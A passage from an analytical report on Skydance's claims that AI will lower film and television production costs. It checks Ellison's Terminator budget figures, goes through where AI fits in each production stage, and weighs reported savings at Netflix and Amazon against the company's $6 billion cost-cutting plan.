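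The settlement limits how many films the company can cut, but it doesn't set a minimum budget for each film. Thirty films a year would cost $3 billion at $100 million each, or $600 million at $20 million each. Seven of the nine films that Skydance has named for 2027 belong to established franchises such as *Sonic the Hedgehog* and *The Lord of the Rings*, which are rarely cheap to make. If those films keep their usual budgets, the savings will have to come from the other 20 or so.

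## 9 November 2026: Ellison's case for AI in film and television production

Ellison gave his fullest argument for AI in filmmaking on 9 November 2026, during Skydance's first earnings call as a merged company. He compared AI to the arrival of computer graphics and digital compositing in the early 1990s, which he credited with *Jurassic Park* and *Terminator 2*. He expected AI to have a greater impact. *AI Slop War* (Strange, 2026) quotes him at length.

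His financial argument was that AI would make budgets "more digestible", so that studios could risk money on original stories with new directors and no star. He returned to *The Terminator*, his example from August, which he said cost $4 million in 1983. This time he added that making it "shot for shot" today would cost between $60 million and $70 million.

Ellison also said that AI makes well-known franchises more valuable, and repeated that it is a tool for artists and "will never be a replacement for them". The comparison with computer graphics and the modern price of *The Terminator* made his argument more substantial and easier to check than it was in August.

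Ellison told the investors that Skydance is developing its own AI tools. He said it was "early days", but that the work so far suggested content would become easier to produce. He doesn't seem to have named a tool, a supplier or a film that was using one. 中金在线's *Skydance(SKYD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call, reports that the company will decide whether to build tools or bring in partners based on the return on investment. GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn* (2026) concludes that it is unclear how far upcoming Skydance projects will use AI, if at all.

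Strange expects Skydance to use AI to make visual effects cheaper, not to replace actors and artists. That is a reasonable guess, but Ellison said that every discipline in the business would use the tools. Lang also raises the possibility that a studio could keep artists in charge of the work but hire fewer of them.

### What *The Terminator* would cost now

Ellison's starting figure of $4 million is probably too low. Most published accounts put the film's budget at about $6.4 million, and the lower figure seems to come from an earlier plan. Cameron also shot the film mainly in 1984. American consumer prices have slightly more than tripled since then, and the comparison below adjusts for that.

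| | Ellison's figures | Published budget |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $4 million in 1983 | $6.4 million in 1984 |
| Rise in consumer prices by 2026 | About 3.3 times | About 3.2 times |
| Original cost in 2026 prices | $13 million | $20 million |
| Ellison's estimate for today (midpoint) | $65 million | $65 million |
| Gap that inflation leaves unexplained | $52 million | $45 million |

Based on the published budget, inflation explains only about a quarter of the increase. Wages may be a better guide than consumer prices, because a film budget is largely pay. American hourly wages have risen nearly fourfold since 1984. Adjusting for that would bring the film's budget to about $25 million, leaving a gap of $40 million.

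The $60–70 million figure is harder to check because Ellison didn't say who had worked it out or what it included. He may well be right about what a major studio would spend, but *The Terminator* wasn't a major studio's production. Hemdale, a small British company, financed most of it, and Orion Pictures distributed it. The average major-studio film cost about $14 million in 1984, more than twice as much. Part of Ellison's gap is therefore the difference between independent and studio budgets, which already existed then.

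Independent producers still make science fiction on that kind of budget. *Ex Machina* (2015) was an original story about a robot, by a writer directing for the first time, with no major star. It cost about $15 million, or roughly $21 million in 2026 prices, which is almost exactly what *The Terminator* cost after inflation, and it won the Academy Award for visual effects. *Ex Machina* takes place mostly inside one house, while *The Terminator* has car chases, gunfights, an exploding tanker and a war in the future, so a modern version of *The Terminator* would cost more, though not necessarily three times as much.

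### What fills the gap

Stars' pay is the largest item in a film's budget, according to The Edge Singapore, which puts the fee for an actor such as Tom Cruise or Brad Pitt at $25–30 million. One such fee would account for more than half of the $45 million gap. But Ellison's example assumes a lead who isn't yet famous, and Schwarzenegger reportedly earned $75,000 for *The Terminator*. If Ellison's estimate leaves out a star's fee, other costs must therefore account for nearly all of the gap.

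Competition between buyers has also raised prices. Rob Rosenberg, former chief lawyer at the cable network Showtime, explains in Fortune (2025) that new streaming services sometimes won projects by paying ten times as much as they needed to. He was describing a period of rapid growth that has ended, but bidding wars also raise what experienced people expect to earn.

| Cost | Why it is higher than in 1984 | What AI could reduce |
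|---|---|---|
| Lead actors | Stars can bring in an audience, and studios compete for them | Very little, unless the studio uses an unknown or synthetic performer |
| Writer, director and producers | Successful ones charge more, and large films have more producers | Little |
| Crew | Higher wages and benefits, and larger crews | Some shooting days, by replacing locations or reshoots |
| Sets, locations and stunts | Permits, safety staff, road closures and transport | Backgrounds, crowds and some dangerous action |
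| Visual effects | Audiences expect detailed effects in many more shots | Probably the most, especially repetitive work |
| Insurance and reserves | More money at risk, and stricter safety rules | Some, if the shoot is shorter and less dangerous |
| Editing, sound and music | More versions, formats and languages | Clean-up, temporary music and dubbing |

Some of the old savings came from working in ways a big company wouldn't allow. Cameron has said he shot the last scene without a permit. A Skydance production would have to pay for the permit and insurance unless it generated the scene with AI.

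Suppose that Ellison's $65 million consists of $20 million for effects, $25 million for filming, $12 million for the cast and leading creative staff, and $8 million for everything else. This split is invented, but not extreme for an action film. If AI halved the cost of effects and cut the cost of filming by a fifth, it would save $15 million, and the film would cost $50 million. That is two and a half times the original budget of $20 million, adjusted for inflation. Even with free effects and half-price filming, the film would cost $32.5 million. AI would have to cut the whole budget by more than two-thirds to bring it back to $20 million.

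### From script to storyboard

How much AI can remove depends on the stage of production. At the start, production staff break the script down into scenes, characters, locations and props to work out a schedule and a budget. Language models can do most of this quickly. *10亿美金估值！好莱坞老炮为何集体投奔这家“AI原生影视公司”？* (复制人写手, 2026) describes PAI, a system from the Californian company Utopai Studios that breaks down scripts and then tracks each character and prop through the production. The article is promotional and gives no error rates, but it is unusually specific about the steps.

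AI can also draft the script. In a 2024 contest on the website No Film School, a professional screenwriter beat an AI entry by less than 1% of the vote, although two human writers had revised the AI's pages. Models have improved a great deal since then, but writing ten good pages is much easier than writing a two-hour story, where a scene on page 15 has to set up one on page 90.

Storyboard artists next draw the main shots. An image generator can produce a polished frame in seconds, and a director can ask for another angle. But the frame may be impossible to film, for instance because the camera would have to be inside a wall. It can also confuse the scene's geography by swapping which side of the street two characters are on. An experienced artist avoids both mistakes by habit. Few people work at this stage, so the savings in pay are small, but finding a problem here can save far more than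 the drawings cost.

### Previsualisation and filming

Previsualisation turns the storyboard into rough moving scenes. Artists traditionally build these in simple 3D, where every object has a size and a position, so the crew can read off the camera height, the lens and how much set to build. A video generator makes a more attractive clip in less time, but the clip contains no reliable measurements. Some artists combine the methods by arranging plain shapes and a virtual camera in 3D, then using a generative model to paint realistic people and buildings over the shapes.

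Filming is usually the most expensive stage per day, because a crew of a hundred or more has to be present whether or not the camera is running. AI can save travel by supplying the landscape behind the actors on a virtual production screen or replacing it later. It can also turn a few extras into a crowd. For *The Terminator*, these tools might have replaced some of the night shooting on the streets of Los Angeles, though they wouldn't have replaced Linda Hamilton's performance as Sarah Connor.

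A studio can also make a feature-length film without filming anything. The fully AI-generated *三星堆：未来往事* (roughly, "Sanxingdui: Memories of the Future") was due to open in Chinese cinemas on 23 October 2026. It was the first such film to receive China's permit for cinema release, according to 新浪娱乐's *AI电影来了，这会是一门好生意吗？* (2026). The permit does not indicate whether audiences will enjoy the film.

Acting is particularly hard to produce with AI. A director can ask an actor to repeat a line more quietly and look up only at the end, and the actor will keep everything else much the same. When a director asks a model for a new version, the face, the timing or the background may change too. 复制人写手 lists convincing performance and purposeful camera movements among the hard parts of AI filmmaking.

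### Isolating figures and building digital elements

After filming, effects artists often need to separate an actor from the background. If the actor stood in front of a green screen, software can remove the green. Otherwise, somebody traces the actor's outline frame by frame, which is called rotoscoping. Film runs at 24 frames a second, so a five-second shot requires 120 outlines. With newer tools, an artist selects the actor once and a model tracks the figure through the shot.

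These tools are least reliable with hair, smoke, glass and fast movement, where a single pixel shows both the actor and the background. The software has to estimate how much of each the pixel contains. If the estimate varies slightly between frames, the edge flickers, and an artist has to repair it. This work is still one of the most promising places to save money, because it takes many hours, involves few creative decisions, and anyone can see whether the result is right.

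Artists also build whatever the camera didn't film. For a digital version of the Terminator's metal skeleton, they would model its shape, add scratches and dirt, give it joints, animate it and light it to match the scene. In 1984 the effects crew used puppets and a stop-motion model that they moved slightly between frames. AI can make a first version of the 3D model from a drawing and copy an actor's movements from ordinary video. Generated models often have untidy surfaces that bend badly when they move, so artists may have to rebuild them before animation.

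A generative model can also skip the 3D skeleton and produce the finished shot directly. This is much faster, but the shot is harder to revise. If the director wants an arm ten centimetres lower, an artist with a 3D model can move it and leave everything else alone. A generated shot contains only pixels, so the artist has to edit the picture or generate it again. Effects supervisors deal with many requests like this, and handling them could use up much of the time saved.

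Lighting is also difficult. If a street lamp stands to the left of the real actor, the skeleton needs a highlight on the same side, a shadow that falls to the right and a reflection in the wet road. Conventional 3D software calculates these from the positions of the objects. A video generator relies on learned patterns of what such scenes usually look like. The result is often good enough, but an audience may notice a wrong shadow without knowing what bothers them.

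### Compositing, sound and dubbing

Compositing combines the actor, the digital elements and the background into one image. Compositors prefer each part as a separate layer, with transparency and depth information, so they can put smoke in front of the skeleton and behind the actor. Many video generators produce a single flat picture. AI can help split it into layers, remove unwanted objects and match colours, but each correction adds work.

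Cinema images also need more detail than online video. The 4K cinema standard has about 8.8 million pixels per frame, compared with 2.1 million for ordinary high-definition video, so upscaling software has to generate more than three-quarters of the pixels. Cinema projection also uses 4,096 levels for each colour, while common video formats use 256, which can leave visible bands in a dark sky. Resolution is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Studios have finished many successful films at about a quarter of 4K resolution, and by 2025 the AI company Luma had a model that produced files in a professional high-colour format.

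AI can remove traffic noise from dialogue, which may save actors from re-recording their lines. It can also produce footsteps, temporary music or a complete soundtrack to match a generated clip. But mixers need dialogue, music and effects on separate tracks. Otherwise they can't turn down the music under a quiet line, or replace the English voices without losing the sound effects.

Dubbing comes last. A conventional dub needs a translator, a writer who fits the lines to the actors' lips, a new cast and a recording studio. AI tools can translate the dialogue, reproduce the actor's voice in another language and alter the mouth movements to match. Jokes and emotional scenes still need careful checking, and altering an actor's mouth changes part of the performance. Skydance could benefit mostly by dubbing old material. It owns hundreds of thousands of hours of series, as well as films, and cheaper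 dubbing could make some of this worth selling in smaller countries.

### The problem of 1,500 shots

A model can do well at all of these stages and still leave a lot of work, because a film needs so many shots that match each other. If a model draws a character correctly in 99% of shots, a film with 1,500 shots will contain 15 where the character looks wrong, and someone has to find and fix them. If only one attempt in ten is good enough to use, the team has to generate and look through 15,000 clips.

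Utopai's PAI tries to keep shots consistent by recording which designs the director has approved or rejected. When someone changes a shot, the system checks whether the change will spoil a later scene and returns the new versions to the director and the team for a decision, according to 复制人写手. This approach is sensible because much of the inconsistency arises when a model generates each clip separately, but people still have to review the film shot by shot. Savings measured on real productions, including some by Netflix, give a better idea of how much time AI saves once that review is included.

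### Did computer graphics make films cheaper?

Ellison's two examples from the 1990s support his claim about creativity better than his claim about budgets. Computer graphics made a new kind of villain possible in *Terminator 2* (1991), but the film cost about $100 million, more than any film before it. That was around 16 times as much as the original, or 12 times after inflation. The digital shots of the liquid-metal villain reportedly cost only $5–6 million, far less than the stunts, the sets and Schwarzenegger, who was by then a star.

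Average film costs also rose as computer graphics spread. According to the studios' trade association, the average film from a major studio cost about $27 million to make in 1990 and $55 million in 2000. Prices in general rose by about a third in that decade, so the average film became more than 50% more expensive in real terms. Stars' pay was rising too, and video and DVD sales gave studios more to spend. It is hard to say how much computer graphics contributed to the increase, but they clearly didn't bring the average down.

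Studios mostly responded to better effects by using more of them. *Jurassic Park* (1993) had about 60 shots with computer-generated dinosaurs. *Avengers: Endgame* (2019) had about 2,500 effects shots, though many of these were small repairs. The price per shot would have to fall by about 98% for 2,500 shots to cost no more than 60. Computing became thousands of times cheaper, but artists' labor didn't, and each shot needed more of their time as audiences got used to better images.

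The other side also has a good case. Computer graphics made many particular jobs cheaper, such as removing a stunt performer's safety wire or filling a stadium with spectators, and helped filmmakers with little money. Gareth Edwards made the effects for *Monsters* (2010) himself with ordinary commercial software, and the film reportedly cost less than $500,000. *Godzilla Minus One* (2023) cost between $10 million and $15 million, and its effects, made by 35 artists, won an Academy Award. Japanese wages are lower than Hollywood's, and the director supervised the effects himself, which saved a lot of revision. But neither film could have been made on its budget with 1984 technology.

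Computer graphics made cheap films more ambitious and allowed expensive films to become more expensive. AI could do the same, but one important difference favours Ellison. Computer graphics replaced models and puppets with thousands of hours of work at a computer, while generative AI reduces those hours. If one artist can finish in a day what used to take a week, the cost of a given shot should fall much further than it did in the 1990s.

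The total cost would still depend on how many shots the studio ordered. Skydance's competitors can buy similar tools, so a superhero film that looks impressive in 2026 may look ordinary in 2030, and directors will ask for more. The simplest way to keep the savings is to set a low budget first and let the filmmakers do as much as they can with it. *Godzilla Minus One* was made roughly this way. A studio that approves a $200 million film and hopes AI will cut the cost to $150 million is more likely to spend the full $200 million on a more elaborate film.

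### Original stories and known franchises

A studio has to pay for advertising as well as production. A film that costs $100 million to make probably needs another $100 million for marketing, according to The Edge Singapore. At the same ratio, the studio would risk $130 million in total on Ellison's $65 million film. If AI cut production costs by 30% and marketing costs stayed the same, the total would fall by 15%, to about $110 million. This would help an original film get approved, but less than a 30% cut in the total would.

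Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, suggests a more radical use of AI. Instead of one blockbuster for more than $200 million, a studio could make three films for $40 million each, or perhaps ten for $10 million each. He argues that more attempts suit a business that depends on a few hits. If each of the ten films had a 10% chance of becoming a hit, the studio would have a 65% chance of getting at least one. The films would also help Skydance fill its 30 release dates a year. But if each of the ten needed a $20 million advertising campaign, advertising would cost $200 million, twice as much as making them.

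Ellison's remark about franchises gives the studio a reason to use the savings differently. If AI lets anyone make a decent-looking film, viewers will have far more to choose from, and a familiar name will help them decide. Nicholas Grous of the investment firm ARK Invest predicts in Fortune (2025) that viewers will see work from before AI as "true art", which will make old favourites such as *Harry Potter* and *Star Wars* more valuable. Skydance would benefit, since Warner made the *Harry Potter* films and HBO Max has a new series based on the books. In its November letter, Skydance counts about forty franchises that have each brought in at least $1 billion over the past 15 years.

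Neither man has much evidence yet. Ellison cited the summer box office and growing use of Paramount+ as signs that audiences will pay extra for "handcrafted" stories. But hardly any AI-generated films had reached cinemas by then, so those results don't show how handmade films perform against them.

If franchises do become more valuable, the safest use of a cheaper production process is to make more sequels. Ellison could reply that every franchise began as an original, as *The Terminator* did, and that a studio which stops making originals will eventually run out of sequels. He could also point to Skydance's *Heart of the Beast*, a recent original film that has earned more than $180 million worldwide. But it stars Brad Pitt, so it is the kind of original that studios already approve, not the bet on unknown people that Ellison described.

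He also knows from experience that a famous name isn't enough. Skydance Media co-produced two later *Terminator* films, *Terminator Genisys* (2015) and *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019). *Dark Fate* had Cameron as a producer, Schwarzenegger and Hamilton in the cast, and the benefit of 35 years of progress in effects. It cost about $185 million and reportedly lost more than $100 million. The original film, which used puppets and had a budget of $6.4 million, earned about $78 million in cinemas.

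## 2025 and 2026: what AI has saved on actual productions

Ellison hasn't named a Skydance film that AI made cheaper, but Netflix and Amazon have both used generative AI in released series. People involved report work done ten times faster, at half the cost, or for less than a third of the budget. Almost all of these figures come from executives and directors with a stake in the tools, and none comes with accounts that an outsider could check. Some figures cover a single scene and others a whole season.

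### Netflix's building collapse and documentary footage

The makers of *The Eternaut* (2025), an Argentine series about a deadly snowfall over Buenos Aires, used generative AI to show a building collapsing. *To what extent is AI being used in movies and TV today?* (Follows, 2026) reports that Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos called this the first generated footage in the final version of a Netflix original. TechRadar reported that Sarandos also said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than with traditional effects, and that the show couldn't have afforded it otherwise. Film Stories puts the series' budget at $15 million.

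If the producers couldn't afford a conventional version, the factor of ten must be an estimate, and AI didn't reduce the budget. Suppose the collapse cost $50,000 with AI and would have cost $500,000 with traditional effects. Without AI, the producers would have left the scene out, so they spent an extra $50,000 rather than saving $450,000, or 3% of the budget. They got a better series for the money, but Ellison promised investors smaller budgets as well as better films.

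A year later, Netflix reported a cost figure for *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary about the founding of the United States. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Sarandos saying that 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage took half the time and half the money. According to POV Magazine, he was comparing it with "previous options", which could mean actors on horseback, conventional effects or drawn animation. These cost very different amounts.

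Episodes run for up to 90 minutes, according to Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to The American Experiment*. If they average 75 minutes, the AI footage makes up 4.5% of the series. Halving its cost would save about 2% of the total if every minute cost the same, but battle scenes cost more than interviews with historians. If the 17 minutes of AI footage would have cost five times as much per minute as the rest, the saving would be nearly 10%.

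By July 2026, productions had used generative AI on about 300 Netflix titles that year, mostly after filming. Netflix told shareholders in a letter, quoted by IBC, that some of these titles would otherwise have had to leave out important shots. In March, Netflix bought InterPositive, Ben Affleck's film technology company, reportedly for up to $600 million. To recover $600 million, Netflix would have to save 3% of one year's $20 billion content budget. Sarandos said in July that it was still "early days" for results from the purchase.

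Sarandos expects Netflix to spend most of the savings on more content. On its July earnings call, Netflix (2026) forecast that content expense would rise about 10% this year, up from an average of 8% a year over the previous five. Live programming explains some of the increase, and spending might have risen faster without AI, but Netflix's total costs aren't falling.

### Amazon's biblical series

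The first season of *House of David*, a drama about the biblical king on Amazon's Prime Video, used AI in 73 of its 850 effects shots, according to UBC Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* reports that the second season had between 350 and 400 AI-generated images.

Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, said each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had expected $12–15 million (Miami Herald, *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*). That is at least 58% below the studios' estimates, and perhaps more than 67%. Ellison's modern *Terminator* would need a similar cut, of more than two-thirds, to return to its original price after inflation.

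The $12–15 million was a guess at the cost of a show on the scale of *Game of Thrones*, not the cost of an earlier season. Jon Erwin, the showrunner, declined to disclose budgets. The second season also moved some filming from Greece to a Los Angeles stage with an LED wall, so virtual production may account for part of the saving. A comparison with the first season's cost per episode would be more useful, but the producers haven't published one.

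Erwin went further with *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-episode prequel starring Ben Kingsley, which came out in May 2026. He filmed all of it in one week on a Los Angeles soundstage with a crew of 100. The crew built palace columns out of cardboard boxes, and AI covered them with carvings. The set had room for only 20 extras, so AI added hundreds more. For the parting of the Red Sea, Erwin generated the water in less than an hour and tried 18 versions. Kingsley then acted in front of a wave on the LED wall.

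Erwin told the newspaper that these methods can be three to five times faster and cost less than 30% as much. But when asked about the extras whom AI had replaced, he said it was wrong to ask what *Moses* would otherwise have cost, because nobody would have made it. If so, a 70% saving would be relative to a production that would never have existed. Erwin also has a commercial interest in these methods, because his Amazon-backed company Innovative Dream plans to rent virtual production facilities to other studios.

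The length of the shoot is better evidence of savings than his percentage. American drama series commonly take eight days or more to film one hour-long episode, while *Moses* filmed all three of its episodes in a week. A schedule that short can save a significant amount of money, even if nobody knows exactly how much.

### From one shot to a whole budget

The percentage that AI effects work saves on a film's total cost is the product of three numbers: the share of the budget spent on effects, the share of that work that uses AI, and the percentage by which AI cuts its cost. If effects are 20% of the budget and AI halves the cost of all of them, the film costs 10% less, or 3.3% less if AI handles only a third of the effects work.

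The media analyst Doug Shapiro breaks down a typical big-budget film's budget of about $200 million in *AI Use Cases in Hollywood*. Leading actors, writers, directors and producers account for 15–20%, the crew and filming for about 50%, and post-production for 25–30%, most of it spent on effects. The table below assumes that effects cost $50 million and the crew and filming $100 million.

| What AI does | Saving | Share of the $200 million |
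|---|---|---|
| Makes one $1 million sequence ten times cheaper | $0.9 million | 0.5% |
| Halves the cost of 8.6% of the effects, the share of AI shots in the first season of *House of David* | $2.2 million | 1.1% |
| Halves the cost of all effects | $25 million | 12.5% |
| Halves the cost of all effects and cuts the cost of crew and filming by a fifth | $45 million | 22.5% |
| Makes all effects free and halves the cost of crew and filming | $100 million | 50% |

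A large saving therefore has to come partly from filming, so *Moses* is more relevant to Ellison's argument than *The Eternaut*, even though its tenfold figure sounds more impressive.

The second row assumes every effects shot costs the same, which is rarely true. Follows checked more than two dozen films and series and found that the AI in professional use is mostly "the boring kind". For *Dune: Part Two*, artists trained a small model to turn characters' eyes blue in about a thousand shots. The software's maker said 40% of the shots needed no correction by hand, which left about 600 that did. Changing the eye colour is also only a small part of making each shot, so a studio could truthfully say it used AI in a thousand shots and still have saved very little.

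### Projects with little to show so far

In 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a model on its library of more than 20,000 films and series, an early test of whether a studio could build AI from its own films. A year later, TheWrap reported that the library was too small to produce the model Lionsgate wanted, although the studio said it was pleased with the partnership. Skydance may have the same problem if it trains its tools only on its own library. Adapting a model that another company has already trained on much more video would probably work better.

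A24, the independent studio behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in June 2026. Google also invested $75 million in the studio, according to Interaksyon's *Google DeepMind signs AI research deal with film studio A24* (2026). The multiyear agreement lets A24 work with other AI companies and doesn't give Google access to A24's library, according to The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24*. The companies haven't reported any savings on a film.

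The animated feature *Critterz* had a planned budget of $30 million, compared with $150–250 million for a Disney animation, according to The Edge Singapore. That would be at least 80% cheaper, but the final cost may differ from the plan, and Disney's films are among the most expensive in animation. *Flow* (2024), a Latvian animated film that won an Academy Award, cost less than $5 million and was made with free 3D software and no generative AI. A small team and a simple visual style can therefore make animation cheap even without AI.

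### How audiences responded

The clearest failure with viewers was *On This Day… 1776*, a series of AI-generated shorts about the American Revolution from the director Darren Aronofsky. After 84,700 views on YouTube, its trailer had 404 likes and 9,994 dislikes, or 96% negative votes, according to Dark Horizons' *Aronofsky’s AI Series “1776” Draws Backlash*. YouTube hides dislikes from the public, so the dislike count is probably an estimate from a browser extension, and some people may have watched only to vote in protest. Reviewers disliked the series too. Futurism's *Slop Begets Slop* points out colonial houses with modern vinyl siding and quotes the *Guardian*'s critic, who called the visual style "ugly as sin".

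*House of David* did much better. Some 44 million people watched the first season. The second, helped by a free trial, brought in more than 500,000 subscriptions in three weeks, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Leans Hard into AI for Biblical Epic ‘House of David’*. At the full price of $8.99, that many subscribers would pay about $4.5 million a month, nearly the reported cost of one episode. AI didn't keep the audience away, but these figures don't show whether viewers liked the AI scenes or even noticed them.

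POV Magazine observes that *The American Experiment* has attracted less criticism than two earlier documentaries, *Roadrunner* and *What Jennifer Did*, whose use of AI viewers found deceptive. *Roadrunner*, for example, used AI to imitate the voice of its late subject, Anthony Bourdain.

Viewers seem to accept generated armies and landscapes around real actors more readily than generated people, but this is only a guess based on a few very different productions. A fair test would show one group a scene with AI effects and another the same scene with conventional effects. If the guess is right, studios will keep paying actors, which limits how much AI can save.

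### Estimates for the whole industry

Consultants and analysts have estimated the total saving in different ways. In 2024, the consulting firm Bain estimated savings for three hypothetical films, and TheWrap's *AI Can Shave Millions From Film Production Costs Without Replacing Creatives* covers the results. Morgan Stanley's *How AI Benefits—and Threatens—the Entertainment Industry* (2025) gives a forecast but doesn't explain the calculation. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* (early 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 people, including studio executives, agents and academics. eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model* collects estimates from two AI studios, Promise and Obsidian, which have an interest in reporting large savings.

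| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Bain | A $50 million comedy | 5–10% |
| Bain | A $100 million family film | 20% |
| Bain | A $200 million science fiction sequel | 15–20% ($30–40 million) |
| Morgan Stanley | All programming at a large media company | About 10% |
| Morgan Stanley | Film and television producers | Up to 30% |
| McKinsey | Particular tasks, mostly before filming | 5–10% higher productivity |
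| Promise | Films that combine actors with AI | 20–50% |
| Obsidian | Productions that use its AI methods | 30–40% |

Bain & Company's figures include more than generative AI. For the science fiction sequel, Bain assumed that the studio would film in front of LED walls, which could halve the number of production weeks and cut the cost of a filming day by up to two-thirds. A studio that bought a video generator but kept filming on location would save less.

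McKinsey estimates that AI could affect about $10 billion of American spending on original content in 2030, roughly 20% of the total. This is the cost of the work AI could change, not the amount it would save. If productivity gains of 5–10% reduced that cost by the same percentage, total spending would fall by 1–2%. If AI halved the cost, total spending would fall by 10%.

Bain based its estimates on 2024 technology, and McKinsey's interviewees were describing early trials, so both sets of figures may be too low for 2027, when better tools will be available. Still, the people Fortune interviewed in 2025 doubted that AI would cut total costs much, given how far the streaming companies' bidding wars had raised prices.

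The major studios released 97 films in 2025, up from 86 in 2024, but spent 4.3% less on making them, or about 15% less per film, according to S&P Global (2026). These figures don't show how much AI saved, because S&P Global doesn't attribute the fall to AI and most of the films were probably in production before the studios used generative AI much. Choosing smaller films can evidently cut the average cost as much as some forecasters expect AI to. If Skydance reports cheaper films in 2027, it will need to explain how much of the change came from AI and how much from choosing smaller films.

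### Franchises, crime series and animation at Skydance

Skydance has the most to save per production on effects-heavy films such as *Man of Tomorrow*. Suppose such a film costs $200 million and 30% of that goes to effects. If AI halves the cost of half the effects work, Skydance saves $15 million, or 7.5% of the budget. To reach Bain's 15–20%, it would also have to film much more in front of screens and spend fewer days filming. It would then have to keep the savings rather than spend them on the production. McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm* puts the budget of the original *Star Wars* at $60 million, adjusted for inflation, and that of the one released in 2019 at about $600 million, despite four decades of improvement in effects technology.

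A crime series such as CBS's *NCIS* offers much less room for savings. Most scenes show actors talking, often on sets that the crew uses all season, and the effects tend to be small jobs such as adding a picture to a computer screen. If an episode costs $5 million and effects take 4% of that, halving their cost saves $100,000, or 2% of the episode's cost, and $2 million over 20 episodes. Erwin's methods for *Moses* would help much less here because the series doesn't have to recreate ancient Egypt. McKinsey also found that studios had adopted AI more slowly for filming than for the work before and after it.

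AI could save a larger percentage on animation, because artists make every image. Morgan Stanley expects AI to help with character design, matching mouths to dialogue, and dubbing. If this kind of work took 60% of a $100 million film's budget and AI cut its cost by a third, the film would cost 20% less. But keeping a character like SpongeBob consistent from shot to shot could offset some of the saving. Cheaper animation would be especially useful for streaming. Netflix expects children's animated series to account for 5% of its content spending this year and 8% of its viewing.

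Skydance may not keep all the savings on series it makes for other companies. McKinsey expects most of the benefit to go to the companies that buy and distribute content, because there are many producers but only seven buyers account for 84% of American content spending. If AI makes *Ted Lasso* cheaper to produce, Apple can ask Warner Bros. Television for a lower price. Skydance is also one of the large buyers, so it can ask its own suppliers for lower prices. It can keep the full saving on series it makes for HBO Max, Paramount+ and CBS, unless it spends the money on more content, as Netflix plans to do.

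## The $6 billion savings plan, the debt and AI's share

Skydance has promised to save at least $6 billion a year within three years. It set out the plan on 9 November, in its shareholder letter and on its first earnings call. All four parts of the plan concern costs other than content, so the target doesn't include savings from cheaper film and series production. The plan includes AI mainly as a tool for office work and programming.

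The spending estimates below are the company's own, as reported in EconoTimes' *Skydance Lays Out Four-Part Plan for at Least $6 Billion in Savings* (2026). Most of the methods come from Lang.

| Part of the plan | Spending in 2026 | Yearly saving (at least) | Size of cut | Main methods | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations, property and facilities | $8 billion | $2.2 billion | 28% | Combining back offices, removing layers of management, using less office space | "AI workflows" for administrative work |
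| Technology | $4 billion | $1.4 billion | 35% | Combining streaming and broadcast systems, merging teams | Coding tools |
| Marketing | $5 billion | $1.0 billion | 20% | Combining campaigns, spending less on promotion | None reported |
| Contractors and suppliers | $9 billion | $1.4 billion | 16% | Using fewer suppliers, negotiating cheaper contracts | Possibly purchasing and payments |
| Total | $26 billion | $6.0 billion | 23% | | |

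The company also wants to "optimise" its content spending of more than $30 billion but has set no savings target for it, according to Ehsan's *Skydance Plans to Cut $6 Billion in Costs After Swallowing Warner Bros* (2026). This supports Lang's report that Ellison left AI savings in film production out of the forecasts, so such savings would come on top of the $6 billion.

The marketing target may be the hardest to reconcile with Ellison's other promises. Skydance wants to cut marketing spending by a fifth while releasing over 50% more films than its two studios did in 2025. It can combine some campaigns, such as those for HBO Max and Paramount+, but each new film still needs its own trailers and posters.

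### How much could come from AI

Skydance hasn't said how much of the $6 billion it expects to save through AI, and it could probably reach most of the target without it. C21Media's *Skydance lays out $6bn savings plan* describes a company combining two streaming services, two large cable portfolios, two groups of studios and overlapping corporate departments. Closing one of two head offices, for example, would save rent without any use of AI.

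Management first expected Paramount's earlier merger with Skydance Media to save $2 billion a year, then raised the target to more than $3 billion. By August 2026, it expected to reach a run rate of over $2.7 billion by the end of the year. In the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Andy Gordon attributed the progress to putting broadcasting and cable under one management team, combining most of the company's studios and centralising shared services. He also mentioned the Oracle system and cheaper cloud computing, but not AI.

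That target was roughly a tenth of Paramount's costs, and $6 billion is about the same share of Skydance's, so the new plan isn't unusually ambitious for the company's size. But the Paramount half has already made its easiest cuts and would now have to find more.

Even Skydance may find it hard to isolate AI's contribution to the savings. Suppose Paramount and Warner each employed 100 people to process invoices. If merging the teams let 140 people do all the work, and AI then reduced that to 100, the merger would have removed 60 jobs and AI would have removed 40. If both companies had introduced the same AI tools before merging, AI would have removed 57 jobs and the merger 43. Either way, 100 people remain, but AI's share of the saving rises from 40% to 57% when it comes first.

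The two parts of the plan that clearly involve AI are worth $3.6 billion. If AI produced 10% of that, it would save $360 million a year, or 6% of the $6 billion target. If it produced 30%, it would save about $1.1 billion, or 18% of the target. The 10% and 30% shares are only illustrations, but a much higher share would leave little of the savings to come from merging departments and closing offices, which the company also counts on.

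As a rough check, suppose Skydance pays its engineers $1.5 billion a year and they spend 40% of their time writing code. Ellison's figure of 50% greater efficiency would cut that time by a third, which is worth $200 million a year, or a seventh of the technology target. Skydance would save the money only if it employed fewer engineers or hired fewer than planned. Ellison has talked about employing ten times as many, so he may prefer to use the extra capacity to build more software.

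AI could also save money by shortening the integration. According to 中金在线, management aims to put HBO Max and Paramount+ on one technical system in about a year, compared with about 18 months for Pluto TV and BET+, and expects AI tools to speed up the work. If running two systems wasted $500 million a year, for example, finishing six months earlier would save $250 million once. In November, Ellison said the company had moved Pluto onto the Paramount+ platform and largely completed the first stage of the integration.

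### AI in the streaming services

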